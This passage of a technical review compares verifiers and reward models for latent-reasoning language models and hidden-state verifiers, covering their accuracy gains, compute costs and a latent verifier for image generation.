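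It is unclear whether scoring after the first loop would work. The candidates already differ by then because each starts from its own noise, but Geiping and colleagues found that different starting noise leads to similar trajectories, so most of the useful differences may appear only after the texts have diverged. The evidence for Huginn therefore concerns scoring finished attempts by their latent trajectories, and Coconut is the relevant case for scoring before the text is written.

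### LatentRM scores thoughts before the answer

Coconut produces all six of its thoughts before it writes anything. You et al. sample several sequences of thoughts, score each one, and decode an answer only from the highest-scoring sequence. This score comes before decoding and can differ between attempts at the same question.

To make the attempts differ, You and colleagues either disable random parts of the network, which is called dropout, or add Gaussian noise ε to each thought,

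h*_t = h_t + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

and compute the next thought from the altered one. In two-dimensional plots, dropout pushes the thoughts in particular directions, while noise scatters them evenly around the original. Dropout gave higher coverage at almost every number of samples, which You and colleagues attribute to hard questions, where the right region lies further from the original thought. Coverage peaked at moderate diversity for both methods, and beyond that point dropout deteriorated faster.

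To label the thoughts, You and colleagues sample eight trajectories for each problem and 128 rollouts from every thought. Each thought's label is the share of its rollouts that succeed. With six thoughts per trajectory, that makes 8 × 6 × 128 = 6,144 completions for one training problem, although each is short. They leave out problems on which all eight trajectories succeed or all eight fail.

LatentRM is a copy of Coconut with an added output that gives a score r_t for the question and the thoughts up to t. During training, a softmax compares the N candidates' scores at the same step:

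p_t(n) = exp(r_t(n)) / Σ_m exp(r_t(m))

The loss is −Σ y_t(n) log p_t(n), summed over steps and candidates, where y_t(n) is the rollout label. Suppose completions from the third thought succeed 60% of the time in one trajectory and 20% of the time in another. The loss is lowest when p is 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so their scores differ by log 3, or 1.10. Success rates of 30% and 10% would give the same difference, so the scores are not probabilities of success.

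This loss suits the task better than the cross-entropy that LTO uses. A classifier trained on separate trajectories can reduce its loss by recognising hard questions, which doesn't help it choose among attempts at the same question. The softmax prevents this because adding the same amount to every attempt's score doesn't change the loss.

LatentRM adds up each trajectory's six scores and chooses the trajectory with the highest total. You et al. justify the sum by showing that it ranks trajectories in the same order as the product of their softmax probabilities. But summing, like multiplying a PRM's forecasts of success, counts early evidence several times. A trajectory that scores 1 on the first five thoughts and −1 on the last has a total of 4. It beats a trajectory that scores 0 on the first three thoughts and 1 on the last three, which has a total of 3, even though the winner's last and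 best-informed score is much worse. The ablations don't include a version that uses only the last score.

### How much of LatentRM's gain is left after the noise

The table compares LatentRM with simpler methods and with versions that lack one part of the design. GSM8K-Hard has the same kind of problems as GSM8K, but with larger numbers.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| One run without dropout | 34.0 | 7.0 |
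| Majority voting | 33.6 | 6.1 |
| LatentRM | 35.4 | 7.8 |
| LatentRM with cross-entropy in place of the softmax | 33.5 | 7.4 |
| LatentRM with labels from the final answer only | 30.7 | 6.0 |
| Untrained scoring head | 28.9 | 5.8 |

You et al. give the number of candidates behind these results as eight in the text and the LatentRM row label, but as 32 in a caption. Eight is more likely to be correct.

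The choice of loss and the use of rollouts both matter in training. With cross-entropy, LatentRM only matches majority voting on GSM8K, as one would expect if the verifier uses some of its capacity to tell easy questions from hard ones. Without rollouts, when every thought is labeled with the outcome of its trajectory, it does worse than majority voting on both datasets.

The untrained head in the last row picks more or less at random, so its 28.9% is roughly the accuracy of a single attempt with dropout. A single Coconut run without dropout gets 34.0%, so dropout lowers accuracy by about five points. Most of LatentRM's 6.5-point gain over a random choice only makes up for that loss. Its gain over the single run without dropout is 1.4 points, or about 18 of the 1,319 test problems.

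With four candidates, LatentRM reaches 34.5% accuracy, well below the 46.7% that a perfect choice among them would achieve (coverage). You et al. write that Coconut with parallel sampling outperforms the same base model with written reasoning, which scores 42.9% in one attempt. This is true of coverage but not of LatentRM's accuracy.

You et al. also used the scores to steer unfinished trajectories. For a budget of 16, their beam search keeps four partial trajectories, extends each in four ways, and keeps the best four. It did about as well as best-of-N on GSM8K and on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, and worse on GSM8K-Hard. They suspect that noisy scores for early thoughts make the search discard trajectories that would have recovered. In a further test, they let the number of thoughts vary between four and six and used the average score per thought instead of the sum. Accuracy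 rose from 32.4% for one run to 33.8% with four candidates and 34.0% with sixteen, so nearly all the gain came from the first four candidates.

A verifier can improve the accuracy of some latent models only slightly. Render-of-Thought, a latent reasoning model with four billion parameters, solves 37.5% of GSM8K problems in one undisturbed run and 39.7% in at least one of 16 sampled runs, so a perfect verifier could add only 2.2 points. For Latent-SFT, built on a model with about a billion parameters, the figures are 44.5% and 64.9%, a gap of 20.4 points. The possible gain depends on the model and the sampling method, so it makes sense to measure it before training a verifier.

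### A good thought can lead to a wrong answer

If a model samples its answer at random after a fixed latent thought, a single answer is weak evidence of the thought's quality. Suppose one thought leads to the right answer 70% of the time and another 50% of the time. With one answer from each, the better thought looks better in 35% of cases, looks worse in 15%, and ties in 50%. Counting each tie as half an error, the comparison is wrong 40% of the time.

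*Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning. For each question, the method samples several latent thoughts, holds each one fixed while sampling several answers from it, and averages the rewards of those answers. The average determines how strongly training reinforces the thought. The method trains the model itself without a learned verifier, but this average is the same quantity as LatentRM's rollout label.

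With a budget of eight answers per question, accuracy on GSM8K was 84.5% for two thoughts with four answers each and 82.5% for four thoughts with two answers each. Better estimates for fewer thoughts helped more than having more thoughts to choose from. LatentRM's accuracy also dropped without rollouts, which is consistent with this result.

Zhao and colleagues then measured how much the choice of thought matters. They sampled four thoughts for each of 256 GSM8K test problems, and 40 answers per thought.

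| | Variance in success rate between thoughts | Variance among answers from the same thought | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0244 | 0.0376 | 1.5 |
| After training | 0.0043 | 0.0568 | 13.1 |

After training, nearly all the variation comes from sampling the answer, which a verifier that reads only the thought can't predict. Even the 0.0043 is probably too high, since about 0.0018 of it is sampling error from estimating each success rate with 32 held-out answers.

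When Zhao and colleagues ranked the trained model's thoughts by one sampled answer each, they got 47% of the comparisons wrong, which is close to guessing. Yet the thought they selected had a success rate only 3.2 points below that of the best of the four. A perfect verifier would thus gain about three points over a nearly random choice, which puts a rough ceiling on what ranking thoughts could achieve in this model. Training had made the thoughts more alike, much as extra passes did for Huginn.

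None of this affects LTO in the same way. Its trajectories contain vectors for every token of the answer, so they largely determine the answer, and one label per trajectory is enough. The drawback is that LTO scores a trajectory only after the model has generated the text.

### Scoring trajectories by energy

An energy function is a reward model with the sign reversed: it gives low values to trajectories that it favours. It can rank candidates, but researchers more often use it to alter a trajectory before the model answers. They compute the direction in which the energy E falls fastest and move the vectors a small step that way:

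h ← h − η∇E(h)

Here η is the step size. Some versions also add a little noise at each step, a procedure called Langevin dynamics. Lowering the energy helps only if low energy correlates with correct answers, which depends on the training.

Johansson (2026), in *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories*, reports a case in which it did not. The energy function combines three things: how well each vector fits the problem, how well neighbouring vectors fit each other, and how smooth the trajectory is. Training requires a reference trajectory to have lower energy than a disturbed copy or one found by the search, by at least a margin m:

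loss = max(0, E(reference) − E(alternative) + m)

This loss contains no term for the answer. On arithmetic expressions, the correlation between final energy and the size of the error was 0.073, so the energy was useless as a score. On logic formulas, minimising the energy made the answers worse. Answers decoded directly from the encoded problem satisfied about 95% of the clauses, while answers decoded after the search satisfied about 56%, below the 87.5% expected from random guessing on three-literal clauses.

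Johansson attributes the logic failure mainly to the decoder, which had not been trained on vectors like those the search produced. These vectors moved further from the original encoding as the search went on. The arithmetic result is weak evidence against energy scores in general, because the networks were small and every method, with or without energy, had near-zero accuracy on that task. A model that can't do arithmetic may have no correctness signal for an energy score to detect. The logic result is more informative because the direct answers were good and the search made them worse.

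A smoothly falling energy is not evidence of correct reasoning either. Chang, Bai and colleagues (*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, 2026) studied Coconut and CODI with base models of three to eight billion parameters. They trained an energy function to fall at every step from the end of the question to the start of the answer, and it did so along 99% of the chains. But these models solved at most 62.1% of GSM8K problems before any intervention, so the energy presumably fell along wrong chains too. The function had learned how far along a chain is rather than whether it is going well.

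Taking small steps to lower this energy raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.4 points across four benchmarks. The effect may be modest partly because the thoughts have limited influence on the answer. When Chang and colleagues removed all of them, only 10.7% of the answers changed. If the same holds for larger latent models in general, a verifier that scores their thoughts can affect only a small share of their answers.

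The best results come from a system whose energy function does get a signal from the target text. In *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a small assistant model produces a few latent thoughts, three Langevin steps adjust them, and a larger frozen model then writes out its reasoning and the answer. Training includes the larger model's prediction loss, whose gradient passes back through the adjustments to the energy function. With Llama-3.1-8B as the larger model, accuracy on GSM8K was 85.3%, compared with 81.0% for the same kind of system without the energy function.

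That gain is for a single attempt. With a majority vote over ten attempts, the two systems scored 90.6% and 90.5%, so the adjustment made individual attempts more reliable but didn't improve the vote. On AQuA, however, with Qwen3-8B as the larger model, the adjusted system kept a lead of more than seven points with ten attempts. Chen and colleagues call their method calibration, meaning the adjustment of the thoughts. The energies are not predicted probabilities. They also don't use the energy to choose among attempts, so their results don't show how well it would rank them.

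### The missing comparison with text verifiers

Du and colleagues write that text-based process verifiers "may not be applicable to the latent space", and You and colleagues also rule out existing PRMs, so neither group runs a text verifier on the same candidates. Apart from variants of their own systems, their accuracy tables include only methods without a trained verifier, such as voting, confidence measures and self-assessment.

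The objection is sound for the thoughts themselves, but the candidates also end in text. Huginn's answers to GSM8K problems are long enough for Du and colleagues to distinguish the first ten tokens from the last ten. An ORM could score those answers, and so could a PRM where they contain written steps. Coconut's text, however, is only a final answer, so a text verifier would practically have to solve the problem again to judge it.

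A fair way to test whether Huginn's latent vectors contain information missing from its text would be to train a text verifier on the same labels and have it choose among the same 20 answers. If the verifier also reached about 38.5% on GSM8K, the vectors would just offer a way to extract, with less compute, information that the text already contains. A clearly lower score would mean that the vectors do contain extra information. LTO's lead over majority voting doesn't settle this, because Cobbe and colleagues showed in 2021 that a trained verifier can select good answers from their text alone.

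## Verifiers that read the hidden states of written solutions

Several recent verifiers score an ordinary language model's solution from its hidden states instead of its text. Like Du and colleagues' Huginn classifier, they read hidden states but do not score before decoding. In the theatre problem, for example, the vector at the end of "96 − 24 = 62" exists only once the model has written that step.

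These verifiers can be compared with text verifiers on the same candidates, a comparison that is missing for Huginn and Coconut. Unlike Huginn, an ordinary model computes the same hidden states, apart from rounding, whenever it processes the same question and text, so anyone with the text and the model could recover everything the hidden states contain about an attempt. Reading them may still save compute, because the generator has already processed the text with billions of parameters and a small verifier can use the result without repeating the work.

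### Five designs

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski et al., 2025) presents LiLaVe, a verifier that reads the hidden states of an answer's last 16 tokens at five layers, 80 vectors in all. It scores each vector with gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small trees. The average of the 80 scores estimates the probability that the answer is right.

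Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, keep one vector per reasoning step, taken just before the break between steps. A two-layer transformer turns the sequence into a single score s. For every pair of a correct solution i and an incorrect solution j to the same problem, the training loss is

log(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

The loss is 0.31 if the correct solution scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. As with LatentRM's softmax, recognising hard problems does not reduce the loss. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, this loss gave a within-question AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.687 for binary cross-entropy.

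*TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses one vector per step, but feeds the sequence to a small language model in place of words. It had no step labels, so it gave every step the label of the final answer, which mislabels the good steps in failed solutions. To reduce the effect of these errors, the verifier divides its probability among three classes: right, wrong and a buffer. The loss for a step is −log(p_right + p_buffer) if the final answer is right and −log(p_wrong + p_buffer) if it is wrong. A verifier that always put all its probability in the buffer would get a loss of zero and learn nothing. Training evidently did not end there, since the three-class version chose better solutions than an ordinary two-class one.

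*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether each step is correct. Its probe processes features of every token in the step with a small transformer, then averages the results. The features are either hidden states from all layers or a combination of attention weights and token scores. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the generator itself labels the steps, given the reference answer.

*CLUE* (2025) scores solutions without training a network. It averages the vectors of past successes and past failures separately, then scores a new solution by which average its vector is closer to.

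| Verifier | Vectors used | Trained part | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiLaVe | 80 per solution | decision trees | about 5,000 answers per benchmark |
| HSRM | one per step | 2 to 3 million parameters | 64 solutions to each of 20 to 500 problems |
| TrajSelector | one per step | 0.6 billion parameters | 133,700 solutions |
| ReProbe | features of every token | under 10 million parameters | about 32,000 solutions with step labels |

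### Results against text verifiers

Piotrowski and colleagues compared LiLaVe with two eight-billion-parameter ORMs on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. LiLaVe had a higher AUROC than one ORM on four of five benchmarks, and than the other on two. On MATH500, LiLaVe's AUROC was 0.88, and the ORMs' were 0.79 and 0.90. Once it had the hidden states, LiLaVe scored 1,319 GSM8K answers in 3.4 seconds on a laptop's processor, while an ORM took nearly 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

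Those AUROCs pool all questions, and LiLaVe was less impressive at choosing among solutions to the same question. With larger numbers of samples, best-of-N using its scores did worse than plain majority voting. Weighting the votes by its scores did best on all four datasets in that test, though it was only slightly better than plain voting on two of them.

In Li and Zhu's main result, HSRM matched or beat EORM, a text verifier with 55 million parameters, in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and dataset. EORM is very small for a text verifier. They also compared HSRM with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM with seven billion parameters. HSRM nearly matched it on GSM8K, but the PRM did better on harder problems, especially those from the AIME.

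In one experiment on GSM8K, a small verifier that read only a solution's last hidden state had a within-question AUROC of 0.691, compared with 0.519 for one that read the text. The hidden state came from a model with 1.7 billion pre-trained parameters. The text verifier had 2.6 million parameters and started from scratch, so it had to learn to read mathematics from solutions to 500 problems. The experiment therefore demonstrates the value of pre-training, which a large PRM also has, and does not establish that vectors contain far more information than text.

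HSRM's lead over untrained scores is small too. Li and Zhu compared it with scores such as the probability of the text, the model's uncertainty and the length of the solution. For each of the 16 combinations, they picked the best untrained score in hindsight, which favours the untrained scores. HSRM won 12, tied two and lost two, with an average lead of 0.6 points.

TrajSelector has the strongest results against large text verifiers. Yu and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen3-8B to 260 problems from six mathematics competitions and tested seven text reward models, most of them PRMs with about seven billion parameters. Adding up the problems solved in each competition gives:

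| Method | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 111 | 108 | 122 | 124 |
| Best of the seven text reward models | 113 | 113 | 122 | 127 |
| TrajSelector | 121 | 124 | 130 | 137 |
| Coverage | 131 | 148 | 161 | 168 |

TrajSelector leads the best text model by 8 to 11 problems at every sample size, even though the best text model can differ between columns of the table. Yu and colleagues report a gap of 4.31 percentage points at N = 32, averaged with equal weight for each competition. They give no error bars, and a lead of ten problems could shrink on another set of competitions.

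The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the vectors. TrajSelector was trained on Qwen3-8B's own solutions, while the text models were used off the shelf. A fairer comparison would use a text verifier of the same size trained on the same 133,700 solutions. Without it, TrajSelector's lead could come from the vectors, the matching training data or both.

Ni and colleagues tested ReProbe on mathematics, planning and general-knowledge questions. With Qwen3-8B, it was slightly worse than the best PRMs at finding wrong steps in mathematics, which all these verifiers were trained on, but better in the other two subjects. Averaged over eight datasets, best-of-N accuracy was 61.9% to 62.8% for four versions of ReProbe and 61.5% for the best PRMs. Accuracy with a single attempt was 59.8%, and coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, was 72.1%, so the verifiers gained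 at most 3.0 of a possible 12.3 percentage points.

ReProbe did less well with Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering. On average, it was better than every PRM at finding wrong steps, but its best-of-10 accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 63.0% for the best PRM. An untrained score based on the probability of the text also reached 60.6%. One possible reason is that a model that reasons at length can correct many of its errors before it answers.

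The text of a solution and the model's hidden states seem to provide partly different signals. Ni and colleagues combined the scores of ReProbe and a PRM using a logistic regression fitted on 200 questions. The combined score detected wrong steps better than either score alone on all three mathematics datasets tested. On GSM8K, for example, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.674 for the combination, 0.613 for the PRM and 0.594 for ReProbe.

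### Two families of verifier in the same system

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest comparison between verifiers that read text and verifiers that read hidden states, because it uses both in the same system with the same generator. The system, VGSC, gives each proposed step two scores. V estimates the probability that the step is correct, and Q estimates the probability that the attempt will reach the right answer from there.

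One of the paper's examples shows why V alone is not enough. A problem defines a sequence by x₁ = a and xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ + 1, and asks how many of the numbers 2^(xₙ) − 1, counting from the first, can be prime. Beam search guided by V computed one term after another, up to x₂₁ = 1,048,576a + 1,048,575. Nearly every step scored 1.000, even though none of them made progress toward the proof.

VGSC combines the scores into a weight

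w = (V × Q)^α

where α sets how much the system trusts the verifiers. It then builds a solution step by step:

1. Sample a next step from the generator.
2. Accept it with probability w. Otherwise sample another, up to five in all.
3. If all five fail, choose one of them with probability proportional to w/(1 − w).

The system writes five solutions this way and takes a majority vote. Suppose one proposed step has V = 0.95 and Q = 0.8, and another has V = 1 and Q = 0.3. With α = 1, VGSC accepts the first 76% of the time and the second 30% of the time. With α = 5, it accepts the first 25% of the time and the second 0.2% of the time.

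The method is justified for α = 1 because, if the scores are accurate, repeated sampling and rejection produces the solutions that the generator would write, in the same proportions, but with the wrong ones removed. The justification is weaker for α = 10, which gives the best results with the PRM. In theory, the score should then be the average of V^α over possible continuations, but VGSC uses the average success rate raised to the power α. If half the continuations are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail, the theoretical score is 0.5 for any α, while VGSC's score is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. At this setting, all five proposals are also rejected in about two thirds of steps, so VGSC usually makes a weighted choice among the five.

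Fadeeva and colleagues built the scores V and Q in two ways. In the PRM family, V is the existing Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and Q is a copy of it with the last four of its 28 layers adapted. In the ReProbe family, V and Q are separate probes with 15 to 19 million parameters each, which read the generator's last layer. In both families, Q's training labels come from ten rollouts per partial solution.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Accuracy is the average percentage over five benchmarks, and compute is an estimate in trillions of arithmetic operations per problem.

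| Method | PRM: accuracy | PRM: compute | ReProbe: accuracy | ReProbe: compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no verifier | 47.9 | 2.1 | 42.1 | 2.2 |
| Majority vote over 25, no verifier | 56.2 | 44.6 | 55.5 | 48.4 |
| Weighted vote over 25 | 59.4 | 253.1 | 55.0 | 49.0 |
| Beam search guided by Q | 58.7 | 211.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 63.1 | 290.2 | 54.9 | 34.9 |
| VGSC, α = 20 | 62.5 | 307.6 | 56.2 | about 36 |

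The last compute figure comes from applying the study's formula to its token count. Accuracy in the top two rows, which use no verifier, differs between the families, by almost six points for a single solution. It is therefore safer to compare gains within each family than accuracies across families.

Weighted voting tests the scores most cleanly because the verifier does not influence what the generator writes. The PRM adds 3.2 points to a plain majority vote and helps on all five benchmarks. ReProbe uses almost no extra compute but lowers the average by 0.5 points. It gains 1.5 points on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and loses 4.2 on CommonsenseQA.

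Ni and colleagues found the reverse, with ReProbe doing best on subjects outside its training. The most likely reason for the difference is the generator. Theirs had eight billion parameters, about as many as the PRMs, while this one has 1.5 billion and specialises in mathematics. Its hidden states may therefore contain little about commonsense questions for a probe to extract, whereas a PRM with seven billion parameters can contribute knowledge that the generator lacks. The choice of layers may also matter, because this probe read only the last layer, while the best probes in the earlier study read all of them.

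When the verifiers guide generation, VGSC with the PRM gains 6.9 points over the plain vote, using 6.5 times the compute. With ReProbe, it gains 0.7 points at the best of four values of α, using about a quarter less compute. Beam search with ReProbe does much worse than voting because it keeps the highest-scoring candidates and so favors those the verifier overrates. VGSC's random acceptance and final vote limit this effect.

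The better family depends on how much compute is available. With about 50 trillion operations, the PRM can score only five solutions, and the weighted vote over them reaches 54.5%. A plain vote over 25 solutions uses less compute and reaches 56.2%. At that level, it is better to use the compute for more samples, or for a small probe that reduces how many tokens the generator writes. With several times as much compute, the PRM's gains are clearly larger.

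The PRM's compute figures for VGSC assume that V and Q share their 24 common layers. In the experiments, V and Q ran as separate models, which by the same formula would take about 470 trillion operations at α = 10 instead of 290 trillion.

VGSC's advantage also varies with the generator. With Llama-3.2-3B and the PRM, it scored 63.3%, against 61.1% for the best alternative, but used 2.4 times the compute. With Gemma-3-4B, it scored only slightly higher than a weighted vote, 70.4% to 70.2%. Fadeeva and colleagues tested the ReProbe family with just one generator.

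Scoring unfinished solutions can also raise coverage, which choosing among finished solutions cannot do. VGSC with the PRM raised coverage from 80% to 85% on 100 MATH problems and from 46% to 52% on 100 OlympiadBench problems.

Steering can also lead a model away from the right answer. One question asks whether "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". The answer is yes, because "pink" falls between them alphabetically. The PRM gave higher scores to solutions that looked for a connection in meaning between the words, and VGSC answered no. A plain majority vote gave the right answer.

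### How early the signal appears

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the first 32 and last 32 token positions to find where in a solution the signal is strongest. Predictions were best near the end but better than chance from the first token, most noticeably on MATH. The researchers suggest using such a verifier to guide decoding from the start. *Tracing the Traces* (2025), which measures how hidden states move during reasoning, likewise found that the signal often appears before the reasoning is complete.

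The first point on LiLaVe's curve may reflect only the question, not the written solution. Piotrowski and colleagues describe each vector as the one the model computes when it generates a given token. If so, the model computes the first vector before it has written any of the solution, and the classifier performs the same task as the probes that score before the first token. Even if the first vector does include the first token, the AUROCs pool all questions, so they may still reflect only question difficulty.

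Within-question AUROC would settle this, but none of these studies reports it at successive points in a solution. Results from different studies give a rough picture:

| Text written so far | Within-question AUROC | Source and task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, since all attempts share the same vectors | any ordinary model |
| Four tokens | 0.496 | Bulut, MATH |
| About 15% | 0.52 | He and colleagues, logical deduction |
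| All | 0.54–0.66 | Li and Zhu, MATH-500 |
| All | 0.64–0.72 | Li and Zhu, GSM8K |
| All, after a separate thinking phase | 0.74 and 0.88 | Li and Zhu, MATH-500, two models |

The rows cover different models and tasks, so they do not form a single curve. But they suggest that most of the ability to rank attempts at the same question comes from text written well after the start. Even with the complete solution, HSRM is far from perfect at ranking these attempts, and on MATH-500 it can be close to guessing.

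The bottom row comes from an experiment with models that think before they answer. Li and Zhu compared a verifier that read vectors from the whole output with one that read only the vectors produced after the thinking ended. For Qwen3-4B, leaving out the thinking raised the within-question AUROC from 0.672 to 0.884. They suggest that vectors from the thinking phase can reflect a wrong idea that the model later abandons. The better ranking raised best-of-8 accuracy by only 0.7 points.

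These results give limited support to the idea of a verifier that scores before any text exists. They show that a small network can extract information about correctness from a large model's hidden states, at least when those states come from a solution that is already right or wrong, but they leave open whether that information is there before the model has worked on the problem.

One way to look for it would be to name a different strategy in each candidate's prompt. A network like HSRM could then be trained to predict the success rate of rollouts under each strategy from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. None of these studies included this experiment. A verifier trained on finished solutions would need retraining first, because the vectors it was trained on already contain the solution's outcome.

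### Moving a verifier to another generator

A PRM can at least take text from any generator as input, but a hidden-state verifier usually can't be used with a different generator at all. HSRM, for example, takes vectors of 2,048 numbers from Qwen3-1.7B and 5,120 from Qwen3-14B, so a verifier built for one doesn't fit the other. Even when the sizes match, two models can represent the same information in different ways. Ni and colleagues list this dependence on the generator as a limitation of ReProbe.

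Li and Zhu report that HSRM also works with Llama models, where it beat EORM in all six comparisons. They trained a new verifier for each model, so the result shows that the method works for another model family, but not that a verifier trained on one model works on another.

Transfer between datasets is easier because the generator stays the same, but it is uneven. LiLaVe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH, close to the 0.88 of a version trained on MATH. The version trained on MATH scored 0.72 on GSM8K, compared with 0.86 for one trained on GSM8K, and 0.53 on simple linear equations, barely better than guessing.

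Piotrowski and colleagues avoided the problem of changing generators by feeding answers written by Phi-3.5-mini through Llama-3.1-8B and scoring Llama's hidden states. The table compares this method with a verifier trained on Phi's own hidden states.

| Benchmark | Phi's hidden states | Llama's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GSM-Symbolic, harder version | 0.78 | 0.76 |
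| Linear equations | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| MATH500 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Llama did not write these answers, yet its vectors predict their correctness almost as well as those of the model that did. Much of the signal must therefore be available to any capable model that reads the question and the answer, rather than being specific to the model that wrote it. However, Llama is the larger model, so its greater ability may make up for some loss of information specific to the writer. The AUROCs are also pooled, so both models' vectors may simply be identifying the same hard questions.

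Used this way, LiLaVe becomes a text verifier and loses most of its savings in computation, because a second model has to process every solution. Retraining often takes less computation. Once the solutions have labels, training ReProbe takes about four hours on one graphics chip, and training LiLaVe takes 15 minutes on an ordinary processor. Retraining is a minor expense for a company that runs one model for millions of users. But someone who compares dozens of models, or who can only get text from a commercial service, will still need a verifier that reads text.

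## Accuracy gained and computation saved when a score picks the candidate

A verifier that scores candidates before decoding saves the computation needed to write out the ones it rejects, but it can't catch mistakes the model hasn't made yet. Suppose a model can use either of two strategies on a question, one with a success rate of 0.8 and the other with 0.4. Choosing at random gives an accuracy of 0.6. A perfect scorer always chooses the better strategy, which raises accuracy to 0.8, and the model writes only one solution. No score given before decoding can do better, because the remaining failures happen while the model writes.

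A perfect grader of finished text can catch those failures, but the model has to write twice as much, one solution with each strategy. The chosen solution is then wrong only when both are, so accuracy is 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88.

Real verifiers fall short of both ceilings. Both solutions are right 32% of the time, and exactly one is right 56% of the time. A grader that picks the right solution in 70% of the cases where only one is right reaches an accuracy of 0.32 + 0.56 × 0.7 = 0.71. An early scorer that picks the better strategy 70% of the time reaches 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. So when both pick correctly 70% of the time, writing out and grading two solutions adds only three percentage points over choosing a strategy early. Li and Zhu's HSRM ranked finished GSM8K solutions about this well, but nobody has shown that an early scorer can match it.

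### A formula for the cost

Let N be the number of candidates, K the number of latent steps in each, L the number of tokens in a written solution, and s the verifier's size as a fraction of the generator's. If one latent step or token costs one unit in the generator, it costs about s units in the verifier. Scoring before decoding then costs

N × K × (1 + s) + L

because the model writes out only the winner. Scoring finished solutions from a model that reasons in text costs

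N × L × (1 + s)

With 16 candidates, 6 latent steps per candidate, 400-token solutions and a verifier small enough to ignore, late scoring requires generating 6,400 tokens. Early scoring requires 96 latent steps and 400 tokens. If a latent step counts the same as a token, that is 496 units, about 13 times less. If the verifier is as large as the generator, the totals are 12,800 for late scoring and 592 for early scoring, about 22 times less.

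If the verifier uses negligible computation, early scoring reduces total computation by a factor of 1/(1/N + K/L). This factor is always below N, because the model still has to write one solution, and below L/K, which is about 67 here. Early scoring therefore saves the most when a short latent phase is followed by a long text.

Current latent reasoning models, by contrast, usually compute more thoughts than answer tokens. Coconut computes six thoughts and then writes an answer of about two tokens, so decoding all 16 candidates for a majority vote takes 16 × 8 = 128 units of computation. LatentRM is a copy of Coconut, so s is 1, and choosing with it takes 16 × 6 × 2 + 2 = 194 units. The verifier therefore adds more computation than it saves. Coconut needs little computation because it doesn't write out its reasoning, which doesn't depend on having a verifier.

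The formula counts operations, not waiting time. A model writes tokens one after another, but most verifiers can process a finished solution in a single pass, so they add less to the wait than to the computation. With enough hardware to write all the candidates in parallel, 16 solutions take about as long as one. Early scoring still saves computation in that case, but the user waits just as long because the model can't start writing a solution until the verifier has picked a candidate.

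### Measured running times

You and colleagues timed Coconut on one H100 graphics processor against the same base model with written reasoning. The table gives seconds per question.

| | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, sampling | 0.050 | 1.322 |
| LatentRM, scoring | none | 0.386 |
| Coconut, total | 0.050 | 1.708 |
| Written reasoning | 0.400 | 9.802 |

Coconut is 8 times faster for one attempt. For 32 attempts, it is 7.4 times faster without the verifier's scoring and 5.7 times faster with it. The speedup comes from latent reasoning. The timings don't separate out answer decoding, so they can't show how much LatentRM saves by decoding only the winner.

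In the same study, one attempt with written reasoning takes 30 times as many decoding steps as a direct answer, and four Coconut candidates take 24 times as many. The figure of 24 excludes LatentRM's own computation, which would roughly double it. By this count, a single written attempt takes less computation than LatentRM's choice among four and is more accurate (42.9% against 34.5% on GSM8K). However, if time grows in proportion to the number of candidates, generating and scoring four Coconut candidates takes roughly 0.2 seconds, half as long as the written attempt.

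Du and colleagues report that Huginn takes 39.5 seconds on average to answer a GSM8K problem on one A100 processor, and that the classifier takes 0.076 seconds to score the answer. Generating twenty candidates one after another would take about 790 seconds, and scoring them would take about 1.5 seconds. The classifier saves no decoding, since it scores finished answers, but it avoids the computation needed to run a large text verifier.

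Parallel sampling can bring the waiting time close to that of a single answer, as Du and colleagues note, but the system still does 20 times the computation for a gain of about six points on GSM8K.

Training the GSM8K classifier took 0.85 hours. This almost certainly excludes the time spent generating the training data, since five answers to each of 7,473 problems would take about 410 hours at 39.5 seconds per answer. Generating answers in batches would shorten this, but it probably still took far longer than the training.

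Running the loop fewer times is a more certain way to save computation. Cutting Huginn's passes from 32 to 16 made the selected answers more accurate and also cut the computation by about half, since each token goes through 68 layers instead of 132.

### A working case from image generation

Early scoring clearly saves time in image generation. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) worked with SANA-Sprint, a generator that can make an image in one step. Its 20 transformer layers turn random noise and a prompt into a compressed representation, which a decoder turns into pixels. The usual verifier re-encodes the finished image with a separate vision model and passes the result to a language model, which estimates the probability that the image matches the prompt.

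The VHS verifier gives the language model the generator's hidden states from layer 7 instead. It therefore skips the later layers, the decoder and the vision model for every candidate except the winner. The table shows the time to generate the candidates and produce the best image.

| Candidates | Usual verifier | VHS | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 554 ms | 363 ms | 34% |
| 4 | 1,108 ms | 565 ms | 49% |
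| 6 | 1,662 ms | 767 ms | 54% |

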